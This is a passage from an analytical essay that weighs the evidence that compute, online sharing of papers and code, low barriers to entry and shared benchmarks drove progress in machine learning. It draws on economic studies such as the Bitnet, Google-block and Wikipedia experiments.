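where *C* is computing power and *b* is the gain from ten times as much of it. They then asked how much of the variation in performance the line explains. In an appendix they repeated the analysis on changes, to see whether larger jumps in computing power came with larger jumps in performance.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained | Variation explained, using changes |
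|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

(Elo points measure a player's strength, and 242 of them is about half the gap between a chess master and a grandmaster.)

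The drop between the last two columns is large. Two steady upward trends will fit a line well even if they are unrelated, and comparing their changes is a standard check for this. Under this check, almost none of the effect remains in chess, and there was no statistically significant effect for forecasts four to seven days ahead. Thompson and colleagues reply that the check is too strict, because designers need time to make use of new hardware. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify the percentages in the fourth column, which attribute to compute every improvement that arrived alongside it.

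Thompson and colleagues attribute 12% of the variation in chess performance to everything other than compute, including better algorithms. They also cite a test indicating that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, whom IBM needed a supercomputer to beat in the 1990s. It is hard to see how algorithms could matter that much and account for at most 12% of the variation.

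Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding reported enough to estimate their computing power, so Thompson and colleagues used tests by the Rosetta@home project, which ran the same program with increasing amounts of computing power. Their text gives gains of 3 to 8% for each tenfold increase, but their table of estimates implies less than one point out of 100. If the table is right, extra computing power did little for a fixed program, and most of the 6.7-point gain came from better programs.

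The oil result rests on one of the four companies that Thompson and colleagues had meant to study. The weather and oil programs may also be less relevant to AI, because they mainly solve equations from physics and don't learn from examples. The study best supports the more modest claim that performance in several fields has risen by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in computing power. To argue that computing power caused the gains, the researchers rely on tests that engineers in these fields carry out themselves. For example, the US weather agency NOAA can let a calculation run for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves.

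### When good results attract compute

Thompson and colleagues also point to spending as evidence of causation. The owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which they would hardly have done unless they thought it worked. But earlier good results may have led the owners to think so, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

Suppose a company finds a better training method. Its models improve, customers and investors notice, and the next year it buys ten times as many chips. Compute and performance have now risen together, so anyone who fitted a line to the data would attribute the improvement to compute, even if the new chips contributed nothing to it.

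Success with AI does seem to lead developers to seek more computing power. Epoch AI suggests that developers in the 2010s kept expanding their GPU clusters because they saw that scaling up deep learning gave good results. Growth in training compute slowed beyond about 10²² FLOP, perhaps because larger runs needed dedicated clusters, though Epoch AI is not confident of this explanation. Epoch AI reports that the AI company Anthropic has more recently sought more compute because demand for its models was growing rapidly. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

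The extra compute can still be useful. Good results can attract compute that produces more good results, so causation can run in both directions. For decades the fall in chip prices had little to do with AI, which should help separate the two effects, but the fall was so steady that there are no years without it for comparison. AI developers now buy so many chips that their success also affects chip design.

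### What controlled runs can settle

An experimenter can break the loop by choosing the compute budgets in advance, so that the results can't have caused them. Developers do this when they train a series of models with the same method and different amounts of compute. The first four of Cireşan's networks are a small example. Training time rose about fivefold and the error fell from 0.49% to 0.35%. At that rate, ten times the compute would remove nearly 40% of the error, but this estimate is rough because the two error rates differ by only 14 misclassified digits.

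The effect of compute at the time of use is even easier to isolate. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let the same trained model write for longer. Bengio and colleagues report that one such model, s1, did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more time. Its weights didn't change, so a better training method can't explain the gain.

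Experiments like these show that more compute improves a given method, at least within the range tested. They don't show how far the improvement continues beyond that range, or whether a lower error will bring any particular new ability. Like ablations, they start from a finished method, so they don't measure the value of the failed attempts that came before it.

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT as for the last, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute. This counts against the view that progress depends on ever larger final training runs. It counts less strongly against the broader claim that more computing power causes progress, since a company can use its chips for experiments instead.

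### Chinese laboratories under export controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. If computing power is decisive, Chinese companies should have struggled to produce good models.

Chinese companies have produced several capable models. Bengio and colleagues single out DeepSeek-R1 for its step-by-step reasoning, and Alibaba's Qwen3 comfortably beat a model trained on openly licensed text. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Chinese-made chips have not closed the hardware gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

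Chinese companies can benefit from compute that other companies paid for, so their progress doesn't necessarily show that compute matters less than American companies think. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose. Followers can also skip many failed experiments by reading published research or just learning that something is possible. Denain and Wu point out that followers would then be expected to spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not, and the evidence is weak because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

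It is also unclear how much the controls reduced anyone's compute. Denain and Wu assume that the two companies mostly used Nvidia's H800, a chip for the Chinese market that matches the restricted H100 in peak arithmetic speed but has slower memory and connections. Both companies rent most of their computing, so a count of chips exported to China could miss some of what they use. A company with $141 million to spend would also have far less compute than OpenAI even if it could buy any chip.

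Knowledge borrowed from other people's models makes compute look less important than it is, while a shortage of money could cause a gap in quality that is wrongly attributed to the chip controls. A better test would follow companies that lost access to chips and companies that kept it, all with similar budgets and similar access to other people's models.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the machines that people already have. Raina and colleagues' timings suggest how strong this effect could be. Their ordinary networks, which use a few large matrices, ran up to 72 times faster on the GPU. They also tried a design in which separate groups of units process overlapping patches of an image, but it uses many small matrices and ran only about 10 times faster. In 2009, this difference was a good reason to choose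 the ordinary networks, regardless of how well they learned.

It is less clear that the lottery decided the contest between neural networks and their main rivals. On MNIST, the trend before 2010 had been towards support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Researchers adapted these to GPUs in 2008, so neural networks were not the only method to benefit from the new chips. Neural networks may have benefited more, or they may have won for other reasons, such as making better use of large datasets. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, ran on GPUs, but so did much of the later work that might have made a rival method competitive.

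Hooker's argument also doesn't settle whether the hardware lottery helped or hurt progress. Nobody knows whether some neglected method would have worked better on different chips. If one would have, GPUs may have delayed research on it while speeding up another line of research.

### Do compute barriers last?

Merity concluded from his experience with the tutorial program that an advantage in compute rarely matters in the long run. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, three servers with four GPUs each were enough. An automated search for good network designs first took at least 32,400 GPU-hours, and just over a year later a similar search took less than 16 hours on one GPU. He suggested as a rule of thumb that a task that needs a cluster in one year can be done on a consumer machine the next. He admitted that this was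 overly optimistic and that the argument didn't hold for every application.

He was right about the direction but too hopeful about the speed. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Combined with the 1.5-fold yearly growth in compute per dollar, this means the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 9 each year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take roughly three to six years. Distillation can shorten the wait, because a small model can learn from a large one that already exists.

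But the performance people want has also risen. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for a leading training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. In both of Merity's examples, someone with a great deal of compute got the result first, and people who knew it could be done then found a cheap way to do it. A newcomer today can match an old result for very little money and still have no chance of training a leading model, so cheaper computing has not removed every barrier to entry.

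### The strength of the case for compute

Modern neural networks are hard to imagine without something like GPU speeds. When one promising run takes six months, few people will make the ten or twenty attempts needed to get it right. The timing also fits. Researchers got a 40-fold speed-up within about three years of CUDA's release, while ordinary price falls, at 1.5-fold growth a year, would have taken about nine years to provide the same gain. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began growing faster around 2010 without a sudden jump, which is what one would expect if researchers took up the new chips gradually.

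There is good evidence that more compute would have brought more progress with any one method, but the evidence for the field as a whole is much weaker. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 49 to 94% is not convincing evidence that compute caused half or more of the progress, given their results when they look at changes. Experiments could have contributed more than the final runs, but there is hardly any public evidence on this. Companies' records of how many experiments they ran before each improvement, and what those experiments cost, would help.

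## Distribution of papers, data and code over the internet

Distributing papers, data and code over the internet is supposed to speed up progress by saving researchers from repeating each other's work and by letting more people build on it. A team that can read another team's result and download its program can quickly reuse work that took months. The best causal evidence comes from studies outside machine learning of what happened when researchers gained or lost access to a network, a search engine or an encyclopedia article.

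### From one result to the next

When a team posts a result, other researchers read it within days, download its data and code, and change something. If the change helps, they post their own version, and someone else starts from that.

In the 1980s, leading electrical engineering journals typically published papers six months after submission (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006, *Restructuring Research*). Well-connected researchers learned of results earlier, at conferences or from drafts that friends mailed them, but everyone else had to wait. Today most machine-learning researchers post their papers, often before peer review, on arXiv, a free server that began in 1991 as a service for physicists.

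Researchers used to share data on physical media, as with the TIMIT speech recordings. They usually didn't share code, so a reader who wanted to try a method had to write the program again from the description in the paper. Donoho recalls that such attempts kept running into undocumented steps. When an attempt failed, it was hard to know whether the original result or the copy was wrong, and experienced researchers became sceptical of everyone else's results. In 1990 the geophysicist Jon Claerbout set out to put his group's software on a CD-ROM so that anyone could reproduce the group's results. He remembers that some people thought the group were "braggarts, liars, or crazy".

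Researchers now share code on GitHub, a website launched in 2008 that stores programs and the history of every change to them. Hugging Face similarly stores datasets and trained models, so a newcomer can start from someone else's weights and skip most of the training. Donoho describes papers as little more than press releases for the data and code, and says that a researcher can be running another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

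How much online distribution speeds up research depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose developing a new idea takes four months, and hearing about the previous result and rebuilding it used to take another eight. Cutting the eight months to almost nothing would raise the number of successive results in a decade from 10 to 30. Cutting the last few days to seconds would then add very little, because each new idea would still take four months. Physicists have had arXiv longer than researchers in any other field, but physics has not obviously sped up the way machine learning has, perhaps because many physics experiments take years.

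### Universities that joined Bitnet

Bitnet was an early academic network that offered email, mailing lists and file transfer, but no web pages. It began in 1981 with a link between Yale and the City University of New York. Other universities joined at different times during the 1980s, which gives economists a natural experiment.

Agrawal and Goldfarb examined every pair among 270 American universities. For each year from 1981 to 1991, they checked whether the two had published a joint paper in any of seven leading electrical engineering journals. They then compared the change in collaboration among pairs where both universities had joined Bitnet with the change among pairs where at least one had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as some universities always having collaborated more.

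Collaboration between two universities rose by about 40% once both had joined the network, with adjustments for research spending, the number of doctorates and other factors. It didn't rise when only one had joined, or in the years before they joined, which is what one would expect if the network caused the increase. But joint papers between any two universities were rare, so the increase amounts to roughly one more pair of universities collaborating for every 1,500 pairs each year.

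Middle-ranked universities gained the most. Their collaboration with top-ranked universities rose by 133%. The effect was largest for pairs close together, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area, so email seems to have been most useful to people who could also meet in person.

Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that they could not fully rule out other reasons why universities joined when they did. They also could not tell whether total research increased, because they counted papers in a fixed set of journals, where one university's extra paper takes another's place.

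*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) compared areas around universities that had joined Bitnet with areas around universities that joined later. Joining added about 0.3 university patents per 100,000 residents. The whole increase came from universities outside cities, and patents by people who had not worked together before grew the most. Company inventors without university connections, who could not use Bitnet, did not patent more. The average university patent received fewer citations than before, although the total number of citations rose. The paper also mentions an earlier study of basic internet access in companies, which found no effect on inventors' productivity.

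The Bitnet studies are good evidence that networks bring more people into research. It is reasonable to compare them with machine learning, because electrical engineering is a closely related field and Bitnet users could exchange data files as well as messages. But the studies are poor evidence of how much arXiv or GitHub added, because many of these universities were going from almost no network to email, while machine-learning researchers had already used email and the web for well over a decade by 2010.

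### Inventors in China after the loss of Google

On 1 June 2014, internet users in China suddenly lost access to Google and its related services. Scientific databases stayed online, so researchers could still access the knowledge in them but had lost one way of finding it. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, studied US patents filed by inventors in China before and after the block. They compared these with similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore.

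The economic value of inventions from China fell by around 8%, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group. Inventors in China also drew less on ideas far from their own area. This narrowing was weaker among inventors with many collaborators, presumably because they could ask a colleague, and stronger in technologies close to science.

Google pulled out of part of the Chinese market in 2010. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, compared economists in China with economists in neighbouring regions and found that the withdrawal reduced output in China by about 28% and citations by 30%. Top scholars lost the most. These effects seem surprisingly large for the loss of one search engine when others were available. Chinese universities were also changing quickly in those years, which may explain part of the drop.

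A similar block would probably hurt machine learning researchers, because their field is close to science and they depend heavily on web search. Yet China's AI companies have produced strong models during the years of the block. A well-funded field can apparently work around the loss of one channel, at least while papers and code remain available through others.

### A randomised experiment with Wikipedia articles

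*Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, by Neil Thompson and Hanley, reports the only randomised experiment in this group. They paid PhD students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and held back the rest. They then compared the wording of each article with that of chemistry papers published before and after that date, giving more weight to rare words. If scientists were reading the uploaded articles, new papers should have become more like those articles than like the ones held back.

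The uploaded articles gained slightly in similarity to papers relative to the other articles, by 0.033 percentage points against an average similarity of about 1.5%. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each uploaded article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. The effect was strongest in introductions and weaker in methods sections, so the articles may have changed how chemists described their work more than what they did in the laboratory. However, the study looked only three to nine months ahead, which is too soon to see many new experiments.

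Research papers cited in the uploaded articles received 91% more citations than papers cited in the held-back ones. Two of the three statistical methods that Thompson and Hanley tried supported this result, but the third showed no significant difference. They also tested a second batch of 45 articles, on econometrics, but these had too few readers for the results to be conclusive.

The benefits went mainly to scientists in the richest countries, with no measurable effect in the poorest. According to an early news report, *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), developing countries benefited more. The finding reversed between versions of the paper, so it deserves little weight. Of all these studies, only the Bitnet ones give much support to the popular idea that free distribution helps outsiders catch up.

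The experiment put randomly chosen articles online, so it provides the most trustworthy evidence of cause and effect of any of the studies. It supports the first step of the loop, because scientists evidently read what is free and easy to find, and soon work it into their papers. But similar wording doesn't show that their methods improved. Encyclopedia articles also lack the runnable code that comes with many machine-learning papers, which readers can improve without rebuilding it first.

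### Open datasets in company research

Researchers at the largest internet companies probably need public data least, because their employers have enormous private collections. In *Data Engineering for Everyone*, Reddi, Diamos and colleagues (2021) checked 1,977 papers that Facebook, Google and Microsoft published between 2015 and 2020. They searched each paper for the datasets it used, then looked for a public download page. They found that 78.3% of the papers used open datasets, and each company's figure was between 77% and 81%.

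Reddi and colleagues say the use of open datasets is increasing. Their yearly counts show a clear rise only at Microsoft, from 72% in 2017 to 87% in 2020, while Google stayed at about 77 or 78% from 2017 onwards.

Companies may use public datasets because everyone else does, even when they have better data of their own. A new method is hard to compare with earlier ones unless researchers test it on the same examples. Sun and colleagues trained networks on private Google images but tested them on standard public benchmarks. The counting method also seems to class a paper as open if it used any open dataset, even if it used a private one too. And companies choose which research to publish, so the private work behind their products is missing from the count. These companies clearly used public datasets in their published research, but nobody has estimated how much slower that research would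 have gone without them.

### Progress came before widespread code sharing

The timing casts some doubt on the claim that shared code drove progress. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that only 11% of empirical papers at five conferences in 2014 came with both open code and open data. A deep learning system had won the ImageNet contest two years earlier, and image recognition was already improving fast. If researchers were building on programs they downloaded from each other, most of those programs must have come from a small minority of papers.

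*Position* (2026), a study of papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, found that the most acknowledged 20% of code repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. Acknowledgements measure reuse only indirectly, but this suggests that a field can get most of the benefit of sharing from a few good releases. If so, the share of papers with code is a poor guide to how much sharing matters.

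Another possible reply is that shared datasets were enough. Of the papers from 2014, 11% had both open code and open data, and another 60% had one or the other. Most of that 60% probably used a public dataset without releasing code. Preprints may also have contained most of what readers needed. Arora and Zhang's very short recipe for an ImageNet model suggests that a skilled reader could have rebuilt such a model from a good description. Free software libraries, which handled the hardest programming, would have made that easier.

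These replies are reasonable, but they defend distribution in general by conceding that most papers' own code was not essential to the early progress. That concession counts against Donoho's view that code sharing was one of three practices the field needed. The replies also make the claim about distribution hard to refute, because if datasets alone, preprints alone or a handful of popular repositories are enough, almost any amount of sharing fits it.

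Shared code seems to make results easier to check. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* uses an earlier study's estimates that others can reproduce 33% of papers that share only data and 86% of papers that share both data and code. Assuming that all papers sharing only one of the two shared data, about 29% of the 2014 papers would have been reproducible, compared with 66% of those from 2024. Some of that gap may exist because careful researchers are more likely to share their code.

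### Code sharing now

By 2024, 64% of the papers in the same survey had both open code and open data, and only 4% had neither. *Paper2Code* (2025) gives a much lower figure for that year, 19.5% of papers at three major machine-learning conferences. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only papers with a GitHub link in the abstract and many authors put the link elsewhere.

Released code is often incomplete or badly documented, and sometimes just a skeleton of the real program, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), a review of earlier work. The conference NeurIPS asks authors to include a licence, which tells others what they may do with the code. Yet *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found that NeurIPS repositories were less likely to have one than those from two similar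 conferences.

Sharing has also started to decline. *Position* reports that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences it covers, and that at two of them the fall began in 2023. The share of papers on topics that call for experiments was rising, so a shift towards theory can't explain the decline. Releases of trained weights fell less sharply. Several of the most acknowledged repositories belong to large general-purpose models whose developers published the weights but not always the training code or data. Where these are missing, other researchers can still build on the model but can't rerun its training.

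### How strong the case for distribution is

Researchers needed some way to share data, but they may not have needed the internet. Once collected, the photographs for the ImageNet contest would have fitted on a hard drive that could be sent by post.

The better argument for distribution is that it lets more people start work on a result within a week, including people who would once have heard about it months late or never. Bitnet gives some support to this, since it brought in universities that had been on the margins of research. But the causal studies measure joint papers, patents and the wording of articles, and none of them tracks how a machine-learning method spreads between teams. It is plausible, perhaps even likely, that distribution sped up AI research, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Researchers could look at papers whose code came out late for an unrelated reason,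 such as a slow legal review at a company. If other teams took much longer to improve on those methods than on similar ones released with code, the delay would give a rough measure of how much sharing code speeds up research.

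## Low barriers to entry

Barriers to entry in research are the money, skill, permission and time someone needs to run a first competitive experiment, meaning one with results comparable to the best published ones. A student who has read about a new method, for example, still needs a machine, software, some training and spare time to improve on it. The argument for low barriers is that as they fell, more people tried things and some of them found better methods. There is good evidence that cheaper tools attracted people to AI, but much less that the extra people produced better methods.

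### How entry got cheaper

Chip companies made GPUs for gamers, so a student could buy one for a few hundred dollars and put it in a desktop computer. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) notes that graduate students used GPUs to train AlexNet, which beat models trained on tens of thousands of CPUs. People who needed a bigger machine could rent one. Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006 and added GPUs in 2010.

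Free software libraries reduced the skill required to build neural networks. Before then, researchers often derived the backpropagation formulas for each new design by hand, then wrote special code to run them on a GPU. With a library such as Theano, from the University of Montreal, a researcher describes the layers, and the library derives the formulas and produces the GPU code. Trying a different design may then require changing only a few lines. Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley, offered something similar for image recognition, along with trained models to download.

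Google released its library TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch about a year later. Google's announcement post, *TensorFlow*, explains that the company's previous system was so closely tied to its own computers that sharing research code with outsiders was nearly impossible. The tutorial program behind Merity's single-GPU record was a free PyTorch example.

In 2011 Andrew Ng also put his Stanford machine-learning course online for free. About 100,000 people enrolled, though far fewer finished.

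Downloadable trained models probably save newcomers the most money. A newcomer can fine-tune such a model, which means training it a little further on examples of one task.

### Why more attempts can raise the best result

A field advances mainly through its best results, and more attempts can improve the best result even if the average attempt gets no better. Suppose the quality of each attempt is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve). If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one attempt falls below *x*, the chance that all *n* attempts do is Φ(*x*)^*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. The table shows how far above average the best attempt is likely to be. Its last column applies this to an imaginary benchmark on which methods' error rates have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

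| Attempts | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 21.9% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 20.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 18.5% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts helps less than the one before, but the gains are substantial.

Newcomers can help a field even if they are somewhat worse than the people already in it. If 900 beginners join 100 experienced researchers, and the average beginner's attempt is half a standard deviation worse, the expected best attempt rises from 2.5 to about 2.8 standard deviations above the experienced researchers' average. If the beginners are a full standard deviation worse, it rises only to about 2.6. Extra attempts can't lower the best result, as long as the experienced researchers keep working as hard as before and people in the field can recognise the best attempt.

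The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. If every pair of attempts has a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.75, a thousand attempts produce about the same gain as a dozen independent ones.

Real attempts are surely correlated, partly because people who use the same free courses, libraries and trained models tend to try similar things. Merity describes how a Facebook team independently developed a similar but much faster version of one of his ideas, and how a team from DeepMind and Oxford University found many of the efficiency gains in his tutorial program. So if he had never entered the field, it would have lost less than the full value of his results.

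### Programming contests with more competitors

Having more competitors may also discourage each of them, since each has a smaller chance of winning. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Software tested their solutions, and correct ones earned more points the sooner they were submitted.

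TopCoder divided entrants into "rooms" of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against others within their room. Room sizes varied, nearly all between 15 and 20, partly because some people who registered didn't turn up. Many rooms received the same problems, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller rooms on each problem, adjusting for competitors' skill ratings. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem pairs.

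| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra competitor | Change in best score per extra competitor |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Drawing on one area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Drawing on several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283 points, so each extra competitor lowered it by less than 2%. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the fall to reduced effort, although they observed only scores. Across all problems, the change in the best score was too small to distinguish from zero.

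Problems that drew on one area usually had a standard solution. One asked how many overlapping playing cards it would take to build a bridge of a given length out from the edge of a table, and 82% of submissions were correct. Problems that drew on several areas were less predictable. One about basketball tactics combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. One competitor wrote afterwards that almost everybody had solved it differently. Extra competitors are most useful in cases like this, because their attempts are closer to independent.

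The difference between the two types of problem is statistically significant, but the 2.2-point gain is small and might not be significant on its own. The study also covers a narrow range of competitor numbers. Under the bell-curve calculation, going from 15 to 20 competitors raises the expected best result by only 0.13 standard deviations, whereas the growth of machine learning multiplied the number of researchers many times over.

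Research probably resembles the less predictable problems when nobody knows which approach will work, as in image recognition around 2010. Making a known type of model larger is more like the problems with standard solutions, where extra competitors lowered the best score. Extra competitors may discourage people less in research, because researchers rarely know how many others are working on the same idea, and several teams can publish useful results. TopCoder's contestants, by contrast, saw a list of their rivals with colour-coded skill ratings. They could not read one another's code until time was up.

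### The release of TensorFlow

In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) used the release of TensorFlow as a natural experiment. The release surprised most people, so companies could not have hired AI staff in anticipation of it. Rock counted the AI skills that companies' employees listed on LinkedIn and compared changes in market value between companies with more and fewer of these skills.

After the release, people added AI skills to their profiles much faster. Among companies that had signalled an investment in AI by hiring people with these skills, each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with about $11 million more in market value. But the companies did not become more productive at the time. Rock suggests that investors expected AI workers to become easier to find, which would make a company's existing data and AI projects more valuable.

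Rock's result holds only if nothing else raised the value of AI companies in particular. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, about four months after the release, may well have done so. As a check, Rock looked at several related skills and found no similar response, but general excitement about AI could have produced the same pattern.

Free libraries such as Theano and Caffe existed before TensorFlow, so the study measures the effect of a popular new library from a large company, which is probably smaller than the effect of having free libraries at all. The study also doesn't measure whether anyone's methods improved. A company's share price can rise because beginners are learning to use existing methods, even if none of them invents a new one.

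### The release of Llama

Meta released its language model Llama, including the trained weights, to researchers on 24 February 2023. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) uses weekly activity on GitHub to examine whether this led to more research. It compares about 6,400 people who had contributed to code for papers on language models with about 4,800 contributors to popular projects unrelated to AI. It excludes Meta's own researchers.

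The language-model researchers' activity fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out Llama, and then climbed for several weeks. The estimated increase ranges from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. Changes to public code rose significantly among academics. The estimate for industry researchers was also positive but not significant, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

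The timing is a serious problem for this comparison because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than three months earlier. Interest in language models was already growing quickly, so people working on unrelated software were a poor guide to what language-model researchers would have done without Llama. A narrower test that stopped just before GPT-4's release in mid-March still showed an increase, but a smaller one. Adjusting for earlier trends made little difference. *Open Sourcing GPTs* warns against strong causal claims, partly because there was no direct record of who used Llama.

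More activity on GitHub isn't necessarily progress, but the paper also mentions test results. GPT-4 was far ahead of Llama and its successor Llama 2 on tests of mathematics and programming. MathCoder and WizardCoder, two models that other developers built on Llama, came close to GPT-4's scores or slightly beat them, according to the models' own documentation. This was progress for researchers who needed a model they could download and modify, but it did little to advance the best result anyone had achieved.

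Other evidence on open-weight models is mostly about use. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights. They note wide agreement that open models benefit research, but little evidence on how. Another paper titled *Position* (2025), which argues that leading companies should have to release small models, calls the spread of Llama a natural experiment. It reports about 15,800 citations of the original Llama paper and 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version. These figures show that Llama was popular, but without a comparison group they can't show how much research would have happened without it.

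### Rising costs at the frontier

Competing with the best models became more expensive even as costs fell for beginners. Varoquaux and colleagues roughly compare the compute needed to train a model in 2013 to a day on a gaming console, and say that by 2020 training required more than the largest supercomputers could provide. They add that because reviewers ask for large experiments, most university laboratories can't afford to produce a publishable result.

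In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied whether the rise of deep learning in 2012 changed who publishes at AI conferences. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, ten of them in AI, between 2000 and 2019. They used the other 47 to estimate how many papers each group of companies or universities would have published at the AI conferences without the rise of deep learning. Large technology companies published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than estimated, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301–500 published 5 fewer.

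Bitnet had roughly the opposite effect, helping middle-ranked universities most. The losses are relative to an estimate, so the lower-ranked universities may still have published more AI papers than before. The analysis also adjusts for the total number of papers at each conference, so rapid growth in companies' papers could make other groups appear to shrink.

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap partly to unequal access to compute. Their analysis of the papers' wording suggests that large technology companies worked more on deep learning than universities did. But the companies also had private data and had been hiring professors. By one count that Ahmed and Wahed cite, large companies recruited 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. So it's hard to tell how much of the gap would have remained if every university had had plenty of GPUs.

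*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that academic-only teams became less common in research that needs a lot of compute. The decline was especially clear for foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks. Costs have risen further since. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading training run costs roughly $500 million. That is more than five times the $90 million annual budget that Ahmed and Wahed give for Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, which they call the largest in the world.

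Many useful problems still need little computing power, however, so a newcomer can run a competitive experiment on them. Varoquaux and colleagues cite research on predicting epilepsy in which logistic regression, a simple method that runs on any laptop, did as well as deep learning. A one-gigabyte model can outline structures in medical images well.

### Did more entrants bring more progress?

Low barriers to entry plausibly contributed to progress in the early 2010s. Researchers disagreed about which approach would work, and one student with a gaming graphics card could run a record-setting experiment. Having more people try ideas is most valuable under those conditions. But the software and model releases that economists have studied came too late to explain why progress sped up. TensorFlow appeared three years after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and Llama more than ten years after.

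The case that low barriers drive progress is weaker for recent frontier models. Training a leading model became far more expensive after 2013, yet progress continued, so it evidently doesn't depend on anyone being able to train a leading model on a home computer. Low barriers may still have helped indirectly, by letting companies hire people who had learned with free tools and borrow ideas from outsiders' papers. Secrecy at the leading laboratories makes this hard to check.

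Nobody seems to have counted how many record-setting methods came from people who could not have entered the field ten years earlier. If most came from established groups that worked faster with better tools, free software libraries would still have contributed to progress, but more by saving experts' time than by letting newcomers in.

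## Shared tests and public rankings

More entrants help a field only if people can tell which attempt worked best. The argument for shared tests is that they help people do this, settle disputes quickly and direct effort towards what works. Rankings on the most popular tests have held up surprisingly well despite years of reuse, which could in theory have ruined the tests. There is much less evidence that the tests sped up progress.

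### From punch cards to leaderboards

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs designed a scanner to compare ways of recognising printed characters. Hardt and Recht recount that they collected 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers, a total of 1,800 characters, and stored them on punch cards as grids of 12 by 12 dots. They tried a method by another researcher, Woody Bledsoe, and reported that they couldn't reproduce his results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman posted him the cards. Bledsoe trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, which may be the first time anyone split a dataset this way. The program got about 60% of the characters wrong.

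Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, while people misread 15.7% of the same characters. But fewer than twenty copies of the data may ever have circulated. Highleyman had left the field by 1963, and benchmarks did not come into wide use until the late 1980s.

The revival began in the mid-1980s, when funders were wary of AI because it had often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed stricter evaluation to overcome their doubts. He had a government standards institute prepare common speech datasets, including TIMIT, and judged his programme by the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* credits DARPA's authority and budget with making shared evaluation the norm and helping to move AI research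 from hand-written rules to machine learning.

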